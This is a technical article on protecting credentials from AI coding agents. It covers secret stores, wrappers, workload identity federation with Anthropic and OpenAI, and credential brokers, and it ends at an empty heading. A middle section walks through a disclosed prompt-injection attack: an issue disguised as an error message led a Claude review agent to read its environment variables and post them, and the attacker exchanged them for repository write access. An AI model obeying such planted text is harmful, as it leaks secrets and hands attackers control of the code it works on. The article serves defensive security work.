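Some credentials may have to stay where the agent can read them. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* describes a key that connects a sandbox to OpenAI's service. Code written by the agent can read that key, so OpenAI restricted it to connecting environments. The application's main API key stays outside the sandbox.

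Vault also has a first credential, the master key that protects its encrypted data. HashiCorp's original design split this key into parts, and by default three people had to supply theirs to unlock Vault. Few teams would do this for every tool, but it avoids leaving the whole key on a disk.

### Wrappers that put the value back

Calling a store directly means changing the program. Van Holsteijn, in *How to get secrets from the Google Secret Manager into your container*, calls that intrusive and offers a wrapper, a small program that starts another one. The wrapper looks for environment variables that refer to a stored secret and replaces each reference with the value. It then starts the original program, unchanged, with the secret in its environment.

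A wrapper keeps secrets out of the project's files, and people often describe it in the same words as the stronger pattern. A control in a LatticeFlow AI framework is titled "Store Secrets in Vaults and Inject at Runtime Only", and calls for injecting them as environment variables. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* states that injecting a stored secret into the environment still exposes it to code the agent writes.

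Some wrappers start the whole agent. *Codex CLI Secrets Defence* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a set-up that loads secrets this way and tells Codex to pass its environment, except for the model providers' API keys, to the commands it runs. The tests can then connect to their database, and the project folder no longer contains a .env file. But throughout the session, any command the agent runs can read the database password.

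Other products give the value to a single program. 1Password and OpenAI released an integration for Codex in May 2026. In *Secure your Codex workflows without exposing secrets*, 1P_Blake (2026), a 1Password community manager, says that the integration issues credentials just in time and keeps them outside the model's context window. According to NHIMG's *Codex access to secrets exposes the limits of agent governance*, it injects variables into the authorised process at runtime. This prevents many accidental leaks, since the value no longer has to pass through a prompt or a file. It may not stop an attacker if the agent wrote the program that receives the variables, or can edit it, because planted text can then lead the agent to make the program display them.

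In AWS's *Use secrets safely with AI Coding Agents*, the agent writes a placeholder in its command, and a wrapper fetches the secret and replaces the placeholder with its value. A hook, a check that runs before each tool call, refuses calls that would read Amazon's store directly, whether through the command line, scripts, MCP tools or a local credential service.

Fetching secrets this way is better than starting the agent with every key loaded, but it has two weak points. First, according to AWS, the secret sits in the wrapper's memory and in the arguments of the program it starts. On Linux, other users on the same machine can normally list a running program's arguments, so they are less private than environment variables. Second, the agent writes the command that receives the secret, so it could pick one that reveals the value unless something limits its choice. The hook can block a forbidden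 call only if it recognises it, and a script can disguise the call. AWS recommends adding narrow permissions, monitoring and network restrictions, which don't depend on recognising the call.

### Mounted secret files

Kubernetes, a system for running containers on many machines, can give a container a secret as an environment variable or as a file. Datadog Security Labs' *Kubernetes security fundamentals part 8* prefers the file because debugging tools often capture environment variables. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which CyberArk quotes, recommends shared volumes held in memory so that the secret never reaches a disk.

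Google Cloud is warier of putting secrets in files, because a flaw that lets an attacker read files then exposes the secret too. An agent with a file reader can read files by design. A mounted file therefore suits the tool's container better than the agent's, where it is readable for as long as the container runs and the attacker needs only its path.

### Secrets for set-up only

Some jobs need a secret only at the beginning, for instance to download private packages. OpenAI's cloud version of Codex has a separate set-up phase for this. According to OpenAI's *Cloud environments*, only set-up scripts can use secrets, and OpenAI removes the secrets from the environment before the agent runs. Ordinary environment variables stay for the whole task, so a developer who stores a key as one loses this protection. Internet access is on during set-up and off by default once the agent starts.

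This avoids having to separate two running processes, because the agent doesn't start until the secret is gone. It works only if the set-up script leaves no copy. In *Codex (Cloud) Secret Injection*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer describes a script that writes a GitHub token into Git's settings so that the package download will work. An OpenAI employee replies that Codex supplies secrets through a short-lived file and deletes it after set-up, and advises running the Git configuration inside the script. Deleting that file doesn't remove the token from Git's settings, so unless the script also removes it, the agent can find it there, as the review agent in *GitInject* found the token that the checkout step had saved.

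A leftover copy of the token can outlast the task. OpenAI caches the container's state after set-up for up to 12 hours, and for business customers, everyone with access to the environment shares that cache. Changing the script or the secrets clears the cache, but if the script still saves the token, the next cache will contain it too.

Set-up is also risky because an infected package, like those that spread Shai-Hulud, would run while the secret and the internet connection are both available. Using a token that can read only the required packages limits the damage if it is stolen.

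The same approach doesn't work for a key that the job needs later. The developer in the thread also wanted to sign the agent's code changes and proposed loading the signing key during set-up, but the key would then have to stay in the container while the agent worked. A separate program could instead sign the changes after the agent finished.

### Credentials created on request

A store can also create a new credential for each request, if the service that the credential is for supports it. The first version of Vault did this for Amazon's cloud, SQL databases and HashiCorp's own Consul. In the launch announcement's example, a program asks for access to a PostgreSQL database and receives a new username and password. Vault deletes the account after an hour unless the program has renewed it. Vault also sets an expiry time in PostgreSQL, so the database can enforce the limit itself.

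Vault records the credential's lifetime in a lease. HashiCorp's *Dynamic secrets management* describes requesting the credential, using it while the lease lasts, and then renewing or revoking it. A tool that needs the credential for only one query can revoke it immediately afterwards. According to HashiCorp's *Lease, renew, and revoke*, revoking the tool's Vault token also revokes every lease created with that token. A team that suspects an intrusion can revoke all credentials of one kind at once, such as every temporary Amazon key.

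Vault's key-value store issues no leases, so an ordinary API key stored there keeps working after the tool has read it, until someone replaces it at the service that issued it. Moving a permanent key into a store changes who can read it and leaves a record of the reads, but a stolen copy is as useful as before.

A thief can use a stolen temporary credential until it expires, and an hour may be enough to copy a whole database. On-demand credentials still help the team respond to a theft. Each session has its own username, so the database's log shows which session's login the thief used, and the team can cancel that login without stopping the other sessions. Lynch and Panchal note that a cheaper option, one account whose password changes regularly, lacks this advantage because several sessions may share the account.

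In 2026 HashiCorp began adapting Vault's policies to agents. Under the announced scheme, an agent acting for a user may do only what the user's permissions, the agent's own permissions and a fixed ceiling all allow. The token sent with a request can also name the one secret that the request may read. In the later public preview, Vault by default rejects requests without such details, according to *Advancing AI agent security in Vault*. These limits reduce what a hijacked agent can read, but planted text can still lead the agent to make a request that the policies allow.

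### Delays, outages and older tools

Every read adds at least one exchange with the store before the real request, and often a login as well. If the store is down, a tool that has to fetch its key can't work, while a program that received its key at start-up keeps working. On-demand credentials add more load, because the store has to create an account and the database has to handle extra connections.

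Many agents working at once can also overload a store. Google Cloud advises teams to plan their quota for the peak, when many programs start together. HashiCorp recommends rate limits on its MCP server, since a compromised or faulty client could flood Vault with requests.

The tool can keep the key in memory for a few minutes and reuse it. If 200 agents each call their own tool every two seconds, a five-minute cache cuts the load on the store from 100 reads a second to fewer than one. The tool can also keep working through a short outage of the store. However, the key stays in memory for longer, a revoked permission may not take effect for five minutes, and the store's log no longer has an entry for every use. Caching is usually still reasonable when the tool is properly separated from the agent, because the cache doesn't let any other process read the key.

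Older tools are harder to adapt to this approach. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) found that most MCP servers take their credentials from command-line arguments or environment variables, often set in a configuration file. Many rely on long-lived API keys because the services behind them don't support OAuth. A team that can't change such a server can run it as another user or in another container, and have a wrapper load the key there. A wrapper around the agent itself gives little protection, but here the key is in an environment variable that the agent's shell can't read.

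This works when the agent can ask the tool for a result, but not when the agent's own commands need the credential, for instance when a test program connects to a database. For tests, a team can supply the password to a temporary database of invented data, which would be of little use to a thief. When the agent's commands have to reach a real service, a network proxy can add the credential to the request on the way, so that it stays outside the agent's environment.

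## Short-lived tokens from workload identity federation

Workload identity federation removes the permanent key that a store still has to hold. The program exchanges an identity token, signed by the platform it runs on, for an access token that expires within minutes or hours. The program still needs a way to obtain the identity token, and on GitHub's runners this was kept in environment variables, as the old keys had been.

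### From cloud builds to model APIs

Cloud providers offered federation years before the model companies did. Google Cloud's *Keyless API authentication* (Rajamani, 2021) presented it as a way for build pipelines and programs on other clouds to call Google's services without the long-lived keys they had been using. That November, GitHub (2021) made identity tokens generally available in GitHub Actions. A workflow could then request a short-lived token from Amazon's, Microsoft's or Google's cloud when deploying, so the team no longer had to store a cloud key with GitHub.

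Anthropic made federation generally available for the Claude API and Claude Code on 17 June 2026, according to its *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* (2026). OpenAI offers it for its API and, in beta, for Codex. Teams that run agents on runners therefore no longer need to put the model's API key in the job, where it had been the one secret they could not easily remove.

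### One exchange, step by step

Suppose a GitHub workflow runs a review agent that calls Claude. According to Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation*, an administrator first registers an issuer, the platform whose signatures Anthropic should trust (here GitHub Actions). The administrator then creates a service account, which is a named identity for a program and has no password. Finally, a federation rule connects the two by stating which of the issuer's identity tokens may act as that service account. In simplified form:

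```
identity token (signed by GitHub)
    issuer:    GitHub Actions
    subject:   repo:example-org/example-repo:ref:refs/heads/main
    audience:  the Claude API
    expires:   in 5 minutes

federation rule
    accept if  issuer, subject and audience are exactly as above
    then issue a token for service account "review-agent",
               for model requests only, valid for up to 10 minutes
```

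The exchange then goes as follows:

1. The job asks GitHub for an identity token and names the audience, meaning the service that will receive it.
2. GitHub signs the token. Its fields, called claims, give the repository, the branch, the event that started the job and other details.
3. Anthropic's client library sends the identity token to Anthropic, along with the ID of the rule it wants to use.
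4. Anthropic checks that the issuer is the registered one, that the signature matches one of GitHub's published keys, that the token has not expired, and that its claims meet every condition in the rule.
5. Anthropic returns an access token for the service account, and the library sends it with each request to Claude.

According to Anthropic's *WIF reference*, an identity token with a unique ID works for only one exchange by default. If a thief submits a token that the job has already used, Anthropic rejects it and records the attempt. A program that resends an old token by mistake produces the same entry, so the entry is a reason to investigate rather than proof of theft. All rejected tokens get the same error message, because a more specific one would help an attacker work out what the rule requires. The administrator can look up the reason for a rejection in the authentication history.

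OpenAI's exchange follows the same steps but uses a service account mapping instead of the rule. If two active mappings match, OpenAI refuses the request rather than choosing one or combining their permissions.

The identity token can also come from other platforms, including Kubernetes and the large clouds, but it has to be a signed statement. For instance, OpenAI's *Configuring workload identity federation for AWS* says that OpenAI accepts identity tokens signed by AWS but not temporary AWS access keys.

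SPIFFE, the standard for short-lived program identities that Vault also accepts, does this job without depending on one cloud provider. As Otsuka and colleagues describe it, an identity service checks properties of a running process before giving it a credential, either a JWT or a certificate. The service can tell apart thousands of copies of one agent running at the same time. OpenAI accepts only JWTs, and its *Configuring workload identity federation for SPIFFE* requires them to include the issuer and the time of issue, which SPIFFE leaves optional. If the identity service checks only the user account or the container, an agent's shell that runs under the same account or in the same container as a trusted tool can get that tool's identity.

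A developer's laptop usually has no platform to confirm the identity of its programs, so Anthropic provides an interactive login for that case. The login saves an access token and a refresh token (a credential for getting new access tokens) in a file that only the user's account can open. The agent's shell usually runs under that account, so it can open the file too.

### How long a stolen token works

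An administrator can set the lifetime of a Claude access token to anything from 60 to 86,400 seconds (24 hours). The default is 3,600 seconds. Anthropic also caps the lifetime at twice the time the identity token has left, but never goes below 60 seconds:

lifetime = max(60, min(lifetime in the rule, 2 × identity token's remaining life))

An identity token with 300 seconds left therefore yields an access token of at most 600 seconds. GitHub's identity tokens last about five minutes, according to Anthropic's *Use WIF with GitHub Actions*, so roughly the same limit always applies to a GitHub workflow. To get the full default hour, a program needs an identity token with at least 30 minutes left. By default, Anthropic rejects identity tokens with a total lifetime of more than an hour, so an access token can last at most two hours, even at the 24-hour setting. An administrator can raise the one-hour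 limit.

OpenAI limits token lifetimes more strictly than Anthropic. According to OpenAI's *Workload identity token exchange*, an access token lasts at most an hour and expires no later than the identity token it came from. The GitHub token that Anthropic exchanges for a ten-minute access token therefore gets a five-minute one from OpenAI.

To compare this with an ordinary API key, suppose a team replaces its key every 90 days and a thief copies it at a random moment. On average the key is halfway through its life, so it has 45 days left. For a federated token the calculation needs one more number, because Anthropic's libraries try to renew a token 120 seconds before it expires. A one-hour token is in use from the moment of issue, with 3,600 seconds left, until renewal, with 120 seconds left. The average is:

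(3,600 + 120) / 2 = 1,860 seconds, or 31 minutes

| Credential | Longest life left when stolen | Average life left when stolen |
|---|---|---|
| API key, replaced every 90 days | 90 days | 45 days |
| Claude token, one hour | 1 hour | 31 minutes |
| Claude token from a GitHub job, ten minutes | 10 minutes | 6 minutes |

On average, a stolen key stays usable about 2,100 times as long as a stolen one-hour token. The real difference is larger for the many teams that never replace their keys. The calculation assumes that the theft is equally likely at any moment, that nobody notices it and revokes the credential early, that renewal works at the first attempt, and that the thief gets only one token. The last assumption fails if the attacker still controls the agent, because the agent can leak each new token as it arrives.

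Half an hour is also plenty of time for an automated attack. A script can start using a stolen token within seconds, and at ten requests a second it could make more than 18,000 requests in 31 minutes. A short lifetime mainly protects against slower attackers, such as someone who finds the token in a log, a saved transcript or a public comment the next day, after it has expired.

### How a hijacked agent could give away its identity

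When a job is allowed to request identity tokens, GitHub puts a web address and a bearer token that authorises requests to it in the job's environment variables. *Poisoning Claude Code* (RyotaK, 2026) describes how an attacker could steal both values from Anthropic's claude-code-action and use them to take over a repository. RyotaK's employer, GMO Flatt Security, published the finding on 1 June 2026, after Anthropic had fixed the problems.

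The attack had five steps:

1. By default, the action ran only for users with write access to the repository. But it also accepted any GitHub App, a kind of automated account that anyone can create, without checking the app's permissions. An app can open an issue in any public repository, even one where nobody has installed it.
2. The attacker's app opened an issue whose text passed for an error message. In trying to recover from the supposed error, the agent read its own process's environment variables.
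3. The agent wrote what it had read into the issue, where the attacker could see it. The workflow allowed it to update issues as part of its job.
4. The attacker used the two values to request an identity token from GitHub. The token stated, with a valid signature, that its holder was that workflow in that repository.
5. The attacker sent the identity token to an Anthropic service that supplies credentials for the Claude GitHub App. The service returned a token with write access to the repository's code, issues, pull requests and workflow files.

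The signature and the exchange worked as intended. The identity token was genuine, but someone other than the workflow was holding it.

The danger was hard to see from the permissions in the workflow file. In the default workflow that Anthropic's set-up created, the job's own GitHub token could only read the code, but the job could also request an identity token, which could be exchanged for a token with write access to the repository. OpenAI's *Configuring workload identity federation for GitHub Actions* notes that the permission to request identity tokens does not itself grant write access. A similar workflow ran in claude-code-action's own repository, so an attacker could have put malicious code into the action and reached the projects that use it.

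RyotaK found a second route that did not need the GitHub App. An example workflow from Anthropic let any user start an agent that sorted new issues, and the agent's summary appeared on a public page. An attacker could get the agent to include the job's GitHub token in that summary, and the token had permission to edit issues. The attacker then had to wait for a trusted user to open an issue that called on Claude, and edit it before the agent read it. The workflow that handled that issue could request identity tokens, and the rest of the attack was the same. Many projects had copied the example. RyotaK's timeline lists the February compromise of Cline as an attack on a similar misconfiguration.

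Stealing the two request values is worse than stealing an access token because they can be used for longer and with more services. Each identity token expires after about five minutes, but GitHub's request address works until the job ends. An attacker who steals the values five minutes into a 30-minute job can get new identity tokens for the remaining 25 minutes. A Claude token obtained at the very end lasts up to ten minutes more, so the attacker can have access for up to 35 minutes after the theft. Whoever makes the request also chooses the token's audience, so an attacker can request separate identity tokens for Anthropic, OpenAI and a cloud provider, and use each wherever a rule accepts that job.

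Hiding the values after the first exchange would be hard, because a long job needs them again. A Claude token from a GitHub job is due for renewal after about eight minutes, and by then the identity token behind it has expired. The library then needs a new identity token, so something in the job has to be able to request one.

### The fixes

RyotaK reported the missing check on 12 January 2026, and Anthropic fixed it four days later by refusing GitHub Apps by default. The remaining problems took until April to fix, after several rounds of patches and bypasses. Anthropic turned off the public summary by default, restricted a GitHub command that could send data to other sites, and made the action ignore issues and comments edited after the workflow started. RyotaK says version 1.0.94 contains all the fixes. Anthropic rated the flaws 7.8 out of 10 and paid $3,800, plus $1,000 for the bypasses.

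According to Anthropic's release notes for version 1.0.77, Claude Code now also removes Anthropic credentials, cloud credentials and GitHub's identity-request token from the environment of the shell and other programs it starts. The harness keeps them, and the commands keep the job's ordinary GitHub token so that scripts can still use GitHub. The removal was automatic only in workflows that let users without write access start the agent. The last stage of RyotaK's second route used a workflow restricted to trusted users, so that version would not have protected it unless the team had turned the removal on.

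The gap that Microsoft (2026) found in the file-reading tool stayed open until May, even though the values had been removed from child processes. RyotaK still advises against letting outsiders start the action, and by June had reported around 50 ways to bypass Claude Code's permission system and run commands. Keeping the request values out of any job that reads text from strangers is therefore a more reliable protection.

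### Separating identity from untrusted text

GitHub makes this separation possible because a workflow can grant the identity permission to one job and not another. Separate steps within a job are not enough, since GitHub gives the request values to the job as a whole. A workflow that sorts issues and then updates a database in the cloud could have two jobs:

```
job 1: read the issue
    may request identity tokens:  no
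    run the agent on the issue's text
    output one category

job 2: update the database
    may request identity tokens:  yes
    stop unless the category is on a fixed list
    exchange the identity token for cloud access
    record the category
```

Planted text can still make the agent pick the wrong category, but the agent can't reveal the means to request an identity token because the first job never has them. The check at the start of the second job is essential because, without it, the agent's output could run as a command. The same could happen in GitHub's template for summarising issues, but here the command would run in a job that can request an identity token.

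The agent in the first job has to call its model, and doing so through federation requires the identity permission that the design is meant to withhold. The team could instead give this job a conventional API key with a low spending limit, but a stolen key would keep working until someone revoked it. Or the job could keep the identity permission, provided that the only rule accepting it gives access to the model and nothing else. A thief could then use the model for free while the job ran and for a few minutes afterwards. This seems the better choice if the team can be sure that no other service accepts the job's identity, including services whose rules the team did not write. The exchange behind the Claude GitHub App was one such service. A broker outside the runner avoids the problem because it can hold the model credential itself.

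### Rules that accept the wrong program

GitHub signs identity tokens for all its customers in the same way, so a valid signature shows only that some workflow on GitHub requested the token. The service relies on its rule to identify the right workflow.

Early rules often failed to do this. Wiz's *Avoiding mistakes with AWS OIDC integration conditions* reports that several groups of researchers found companies in 2023 whose AWS rules did not check the subject claim, so any GitHub user could write a workflow that took on the company's cloud role. According to AWS's *Identity-provider controls for shared OIDC providers*, AWS now refuses to create or update a role for GitHub Actions without a condition on the subject claim. Since February 2026, AWS (2026) has also let customers check claims specific to GitHub, such as those already used in other services' rules.

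A rule with a subject condition can still be too broad.

| What the rule requires | Who can use it |
|---|---|
| A token signed by GitHub | Anyone with a GitHub account |
| Any repository in the organisation | Anyone who can hijack a job in the organisation's weakest repository |
| A certain workflow name, in any repository | Anyone who gives a workflow that name |
| One repository and its main branch | Any job that runs on that branch and may request identity tokens |
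| One repository and a deployment environment that needs a reviewer's approval | Jobs that a reviewer has approved |

Unit 42 illustrates the second row with an organisation that has two repositories. One is an ordinary project with a flaw in its build, which gets little attention because the project has no access to anything important. The other manages the company's cloud systems and has a secure build. If the cloud's rule accepts every repository in the organisation, an attacker who runs code in the first repository's build can request an identity token there and use it to reach the second repository's cloud resources. The flaw in the first repository can be an agent that reads public issues.

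The third row applies to claims that GitHub signs but users choose, such as workflow, branch and environment names. A rule should therefore never rely on one of these names alone. OpenAI recommends checking the full path of the workflow file together with its branch, because several files can share a workflow name.

Teams that run agents may also overestimate the protection in the fourth row. Anthropic suggests tying a rule to the main branch to exclude pull requests and other branches. But when a new issue triggers a workflow, GitHub runs it on the repository's default branch, which is usually the main one. A rule meant for deployments can therefore accept an agent that reads strangers' issues, if that agent's job may request identity tokens. The rule excludes that agent if it also requires the deployment's workflow file or triggering event.

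Anthropic and OpenAI both let a rule match the beginning of a token's subject by ending the pattern with a wildcard. Anthropic rejects rules that check only the audience, and OpenAI rejects a wildcard with nothing before it. Neither documented check appears to block a rule that accepts every subject beginning with "repo:", which is how all GitHub subjects begin by default.

Even a narrow rule can accept the wrong repository if it relies on names. When a GitHub organisation is renamed or deleted, someone else can register the old name, and a workflow under that name used to get exactly the same subject as the original. Tal Skverer reported this to the affected vendors in February 2025. In April 2026 GitHub responded by adding permanent ID numbers for the owner and the repository to the subject.

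Boost Security's *Sleeper Squats* describes a flaw in the first version of that fix. GitHub joined each name to its number with a hyphen, but names can contain hyphens. An attacker could register an organisation whose name was the victim's name, a hyphen and the victim's number. The attacker's subject in the old format would then be identical to the victim's subject in the new format. A team that followed GitHub's instructions and copied its new subject into a cloud rule would have let the attacker in. GitHub withdrew the feature about an hour after Boost Security reported the flaw, and there was no evidence that anyone had lost data. GitHub later replaced the hyphen with an @ sign, which names cannot contain.

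GitHub (2026) uses the new format for repositories created after 15 July 2026, and for older ones renamed or transferred after that date. Other existing repositories keep the old format until their owners switch. PyPI, the main registry of Python packages, was never exposed to this, because it checks the owner's ID number and ignores the text of the subject.

The build service can also give a token to the wrong person. Unit 42 found that CircleCI, a competitor of GitHub Actions, had issued tokens with a project's identity to pull requests from strangers' forks, so anyone could get one by proposing a change. In June 2023 CircleCI began withholding these tokens from forks by default.

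Federation can also work in the other direction, with the agent's vendor as issuer. One of Anthropic's agent products presents identity tokens to its customers' systems, so Anthropic stores no long-lived credentials for them. Here the customer writes the rule for which tokens to accept. The rule can accept only the exact subjects of particular agents, or any subject that begins with the organisation's prefix. A prefix rule is easier to maintain, but it lets a hijacked agent with a minor job use access meant for another agent.

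### Keys left behind

A team can set up federation correctly and still run on its old API key without noticing. Anthropic's libraries look for credentials in a fixed order and use the first they find:

1. a credential that the program's own code supplies;
2. an API key or access token in an environment variable;
3. a configuration profile that an environment variable names;
4. the environment variables for federation;
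5. the default configuration profile.

If the old permanent key is still in the environment, the library uses it instead of federation. The program works, so nobody has a reason to look for the key, and planted text can still make the agent leak it. If the environment variable is set but empty, the library still chooses it over federation and fails to log in, which at least draws attention to the problem.

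Anthropic recommends migrating from a key to federation in four steps. The team first sets up federation alongside the key, then runs a command in Anthropic's tool to check which credential the program is using. Next, it removes the key from every place that supplies it, including the build service's secrets, the container's settings and developers' shell configuration files. Finally, it revokes the key. This last step matters most for security, because it also disables copies the team has forgotten about.

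Codex uses the opposite order. If either of its two federation variables is present, it uses federation instead of API keys, access tokens and saved logins. If only one is set, Codex reports an incomplete configuration instead of silently falling back to the old key. This is the safer default for a migration, but it does not protect the old key from theft, because the agent's shell can still read a key that Codex ignores.

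Federation also creates files worth protecting. Anthropic's libraries save the current access token on disk when the program uses a profile, and Anthropic's instructions for GitHub have the job write its identity token to a temporary file. Once the library has exchanged that identity token, a stolen copy can't be exchanged with Anthropic again. But for long jobs, the instructions suggest fetching a new token at intervals, so the file may hold an unused one when the agent reads it.

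### Permissions that are too broad

A thief who steals a short-lived token can still perform any operation the token's scope permits until it expires. By default, a federated Claude token has the same access as an API key for its workspace (a subdivision of a company's account), so it can manage files, skills and hosted agents as well as call models. Anthropic offers a narrower scope for programs that only need to call models, as most review agents do. It doesn't offer scopes for individual files or for read-only access.

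The administrator scope is the most dangerous because a thief's access can outlast the stolen token. The scope covers the organisation's members, workspaces and API keys, and allows the token's holder to create some kinds of federation rule. A thief could apparently add a rule that accepts their own repository, then use a fresh identity token to regain access after the stolen token expired. Anthropic limits such rules to ordinary access within workspaces, so the thief could not use them to regain administrator rights.

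OpenAI's federated tokens cannot call its administrative endpoints. A team can restrict their other permissions in the mapping. If it leaves the permissions field blank, the token gets the service account's permissions, so a widely used service account is a poor choice for an agent.

Giving each agent its own service account has the same advantages as giving each workflow its own key, because Anthropic records every exchange and request under the service account that made it.

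### Tokens tied to a private key

Federated tokens from Anthropic and OpenAI are still bearer tokens. A sender-constrained token, which needs proof of a private key, is harder to reuse. The best-known method for ordinary web requests is DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), an internet standard from 2023:

1. The client creates a pair of keys, one private and one public. When it requests an access token, it proves that it has the private key, and the service ties the token to the public one.
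2. For each request, the client signs a short proof with the private key. The proof names the type of request, its address and the time, and includes a unique ID and a hash of the access token.
3. The service checks that the key behind the signature is the one tied to the token, and that the proof is recent and matches the request.

With DPoP, a thief who finds the access token in a log or a public comment cannot use it, because they cannot sign a proof. DPoP would be a good defence against many of the leaks through GitHub comments, if the attacker got only the token.

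Binding a token to a private key fails when the attacker controls an agent that can reach the key. If the agent's shell can read the key from a file or environment variable, planted text can make the agent send out both the token and the key, and the attacker can then sign proofs anywhere. Storing the key in a security chip, or in a process that the agent cannot inspect, prevents copying. The attacker can still have the agent make requests, which the chip or process will sign, and may also collect signed proofs for later. A service can prevent their later use by requiring each proof to include a recent value that the service has chosen.

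OpenAI offers some of the same protection by letting a program identify itself with a certificate instead of an identity token. The program must then present an accepted certificate with each API request, so a stolen access token is not enough on its own. But OpenAI checks the certificate and the token separately, so a thief could use a token stolen from one program with a certificate from another, provided that OpenAI accepts that certificate for the same account.

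## Brokers that attach the credential outside the agent

An agent can still read a short-lived token, so planted text can make the agent leak it. A credential broker can remove even that token from the agent's environment by attaching the real credential outside it.

A broker also works for commands the agent composes itself, unlike a separate tool that fetches its own key. It can attach the model's API key to calls to the model too, so that key no longer has to be on the runner.

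### One request through a broker

Suppose an agent needs an invoice from a billing service. In simplified form:

```
agent sends:     get invoice 1042 from billing.example
                 key: PLACEHOLDER

broker's rule:   agent "invoice-helper" may call billing.example
                 send BILLING_KEY as the key

broker sends:    get invoice 1042 from billing.example
                 key: (the real value)
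```

The request goes through these steps:

1. A program in the agent's environment sends the request. It includes no key, or a placeholder if the program won't run without one.
2. The program's proxy settings, or the network's own rules, direct the request to the broker.
3. The broker checks which agent is calling, often by a token that works only at the broker.
4. The broker looks up the destination in its rules. If no rule matches, it refuses the request or forwards it without a credential.
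5. If a rule matches, the broker adds the credential and forwards the request.
6. The service answers, and the broker passes the answer back.

ZenML's *Credential proxy* demonstrates this with three containers on one computer. The agent's commands run in the first, a proxy in the second holds a token, and a mock wiki in the third answers only requests that include the token. The agent requested a page without the token, the proxy added the token to the request, and the wiki returned the page. The token was still stored in an environment variable, but that variable was in the proxy's container, where none of the agent's commands run.

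The agent's container did hold a token for the proxy. A hijacked agent could leak this token, but the wiki would not accept it, and an attacker could use it only if they could reach the proxy over the network. A broker should therefore not be open to the internet.

Infisical's *Agent Proxy* documentation describes a commercial broker in which the agent and the proxy have separate identities. The proxy's identity needs permission to read the stored secrets, but the agent's identity should not have this permission because it would let the agent bypass the proxy.

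### Encrypted connections

Most services use HTTPS, which encrypts requests between the program and the service. An ordinary proxy can see which site the program is connecting to but not the request itself, so it can't add a key. Anthropic describes three ways around this in its guide to deploying agents securely.

Some programs have a setting that lets the user change the address they call. Claude Code, for example, can send its model requests unencrypted to a nearby broker, which adds the key and opens its own encrypted connection to Anthropic. This is simple, but Claude Code's setting covers only model requests.

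For other services, a team can use a separate tool, as it can for a secret store. The tool makes its own encrypted connection to the service, so nobody has to intercept traffic.

The most general method is a proxy that decrypts the traffic. When a program connects to a site, the proxy presents its own certificate for that site. The program accepts the certificate because the team has configured the agent's environment to trust the proxy's certificate authority, which signed it. The proxy then decrypts the request, adds the credential, and encrypts the request again for the real service.

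This works for any service reached over HTTP, but it lets the broker read everything the agent sends and receives through it, including data unrelated to credentials. The signing key is also a new secret. Anyone who steals it and can intercept the agent's traffic can impersonate any website to the agent, so the key must stay outside the agent's container.

Some connections, such as SSH logins to other machines, don't use HTTP. *CapSeal* (2026) describes a research prototype of a broker with separate components for HTTP and SSH. The agent asks for limited permission to perform an operation, and the broker performs it with a secret that the agent never receives.

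### Three models of brokering

*Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)* (Hartman, 2026) describes three ways for a broker to give an agent access. Hartman, who works at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, published the proposal as an Internet-Draft on 29 March 2026. An Internet-Draft is a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many internet standards. Hartman submitted this one as an individual, so it has no official standing. It was due to expire on 30 September 2026, and no later version appears to have replaced it. *Credential Delegation Protocol for AI Agents in Multi-System Environments* (Sweeney, 2026) proposed another protocol in July, also as an individual submission.

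In Hartman's proxy gateway model, the broker handles every request as described above, and the agent never holds a credential for the service.

In the token-issuing model, the broker uses the long-lived credential to obtain a short-lived one with narrow permissions and gives that to the agent, which then calls the service directly. The large cloud providers can issue such credentials, and GitHub can issue temporary tokens limited to certain repositories.

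In the scheduled-revocation model, the broker gives the agent the real long-lived key and arranges to revoke it when the task ends or a time limit passes. Hartman recommends this only for old services that leave no alternative. If the revocation fails, the key keeps working indefinitely. If it succeeds, someone has to create a new key for the next task, and any other program using the old key stops working.

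| | Proxy gateway | Token issuing | Scheduled revocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent holds | No credential for the service | A temporary credential | The real key |
| What a thief can take from the agent | Nothing that the service accepts | A token that works until it expires | A key that works until someone revokes it |
| Added delay | An extra hop on every request | One exchange per token | None on requests |
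| Which services it works with | Any, if the broker knows how the service expects the key | Those that can issue short-lived credentials | Any that lets the broker revoke keys |

The difference in delay depends on how often the agent calls the service. Hartman's sample request is for a token that lasts 60 seconds. If the agent makes ten calls a second for a minute, a proxy gateway handles 600 requests, while a broker that issues tokens handles one. If the agent makes one call every five minutes, it needs a new token each time, and the broker loses its speed advantage.

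Reliability similarly depends on the token's lifetime. Hartman lists the proxy as a single point of failure and says that token issuing has none. But in Hartman's design, the broker must refuse to issue tokens if its credential store, policy service or audit log is down. An agent with a 60-second token can therefore keep working for at most a minute after one of them fails.

In Hartman's design, the agent must submit a signed request for each credential, naming the service, the action and the reason. The policy software must ignore the reason, because a hijacked agent could write a persuasive one. Hartman concludes that this removes the risk completely if developers follow the specification. But a person who approves a riskier request also sees the reason and could still be persuaded by it.

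### The argument over which model to prefer

Hartman recommends issuing short-lived tokens wherever a service supports them. The agent calls the service directly, so the broker doesn't become a bottleneck, and a stolen token soon expires. Cloud providers already issue such tokens on a very large scale.

Posta, in *Credential Injection Patterns for AI Agents*, argues that for most companies the proxy gateway should come first. The post is about agentgateway, an open-source proxy, and the company Solo sells a version of it that works this way. Posta's first reason is that a short-lived token is still a reusable secret, held by a program that people have good reason not to trust with one. The second is that sender-constrained tokens, which Hartman relies on to make stolen tokens useless, work only if the service checks the proof of possession with each request. According to Posta, GitHub's personal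 access tokens, ordinary API keys and most tokens for online business software have no such check.

Hartman and Posta disagree less than they seem to. Hartman requires sender-constrained tokens to prevent reuse, and wants a proxy to check them for services that can't. If Posta is right about how few services can, a team that followed Hartman's full design would send most of its traffic through a proxy. But Hartman's basic version, which suits a home user or a small team, leaves out sender-constrained tokens, so a team that stopped there would be giving its agents bearer tokens.

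Posta's position is more convincing for an agent that reads text from strangers, because with a proxy the agent has no credential to leak that the service would accept. Issuing tokens suits agents that make many calls to a cloud provider, where a proxy would be slow and the provider can limit a token to one task.

A proxy gateway still has to obtain credentials. Posta notes that GitHub, Slack, Salesforce and Jira don't accept a company's own login tokens in exchange for theirs. In Solo's version of the gateway, the agent's first call to such a service therefore fails and returns a web address. The user opens it in a browser and gives consent, and the gateway stores the resulting token under that user's name. Later calls for the same user go through without the agent receiving the token.

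### Brokers in vendors' own products

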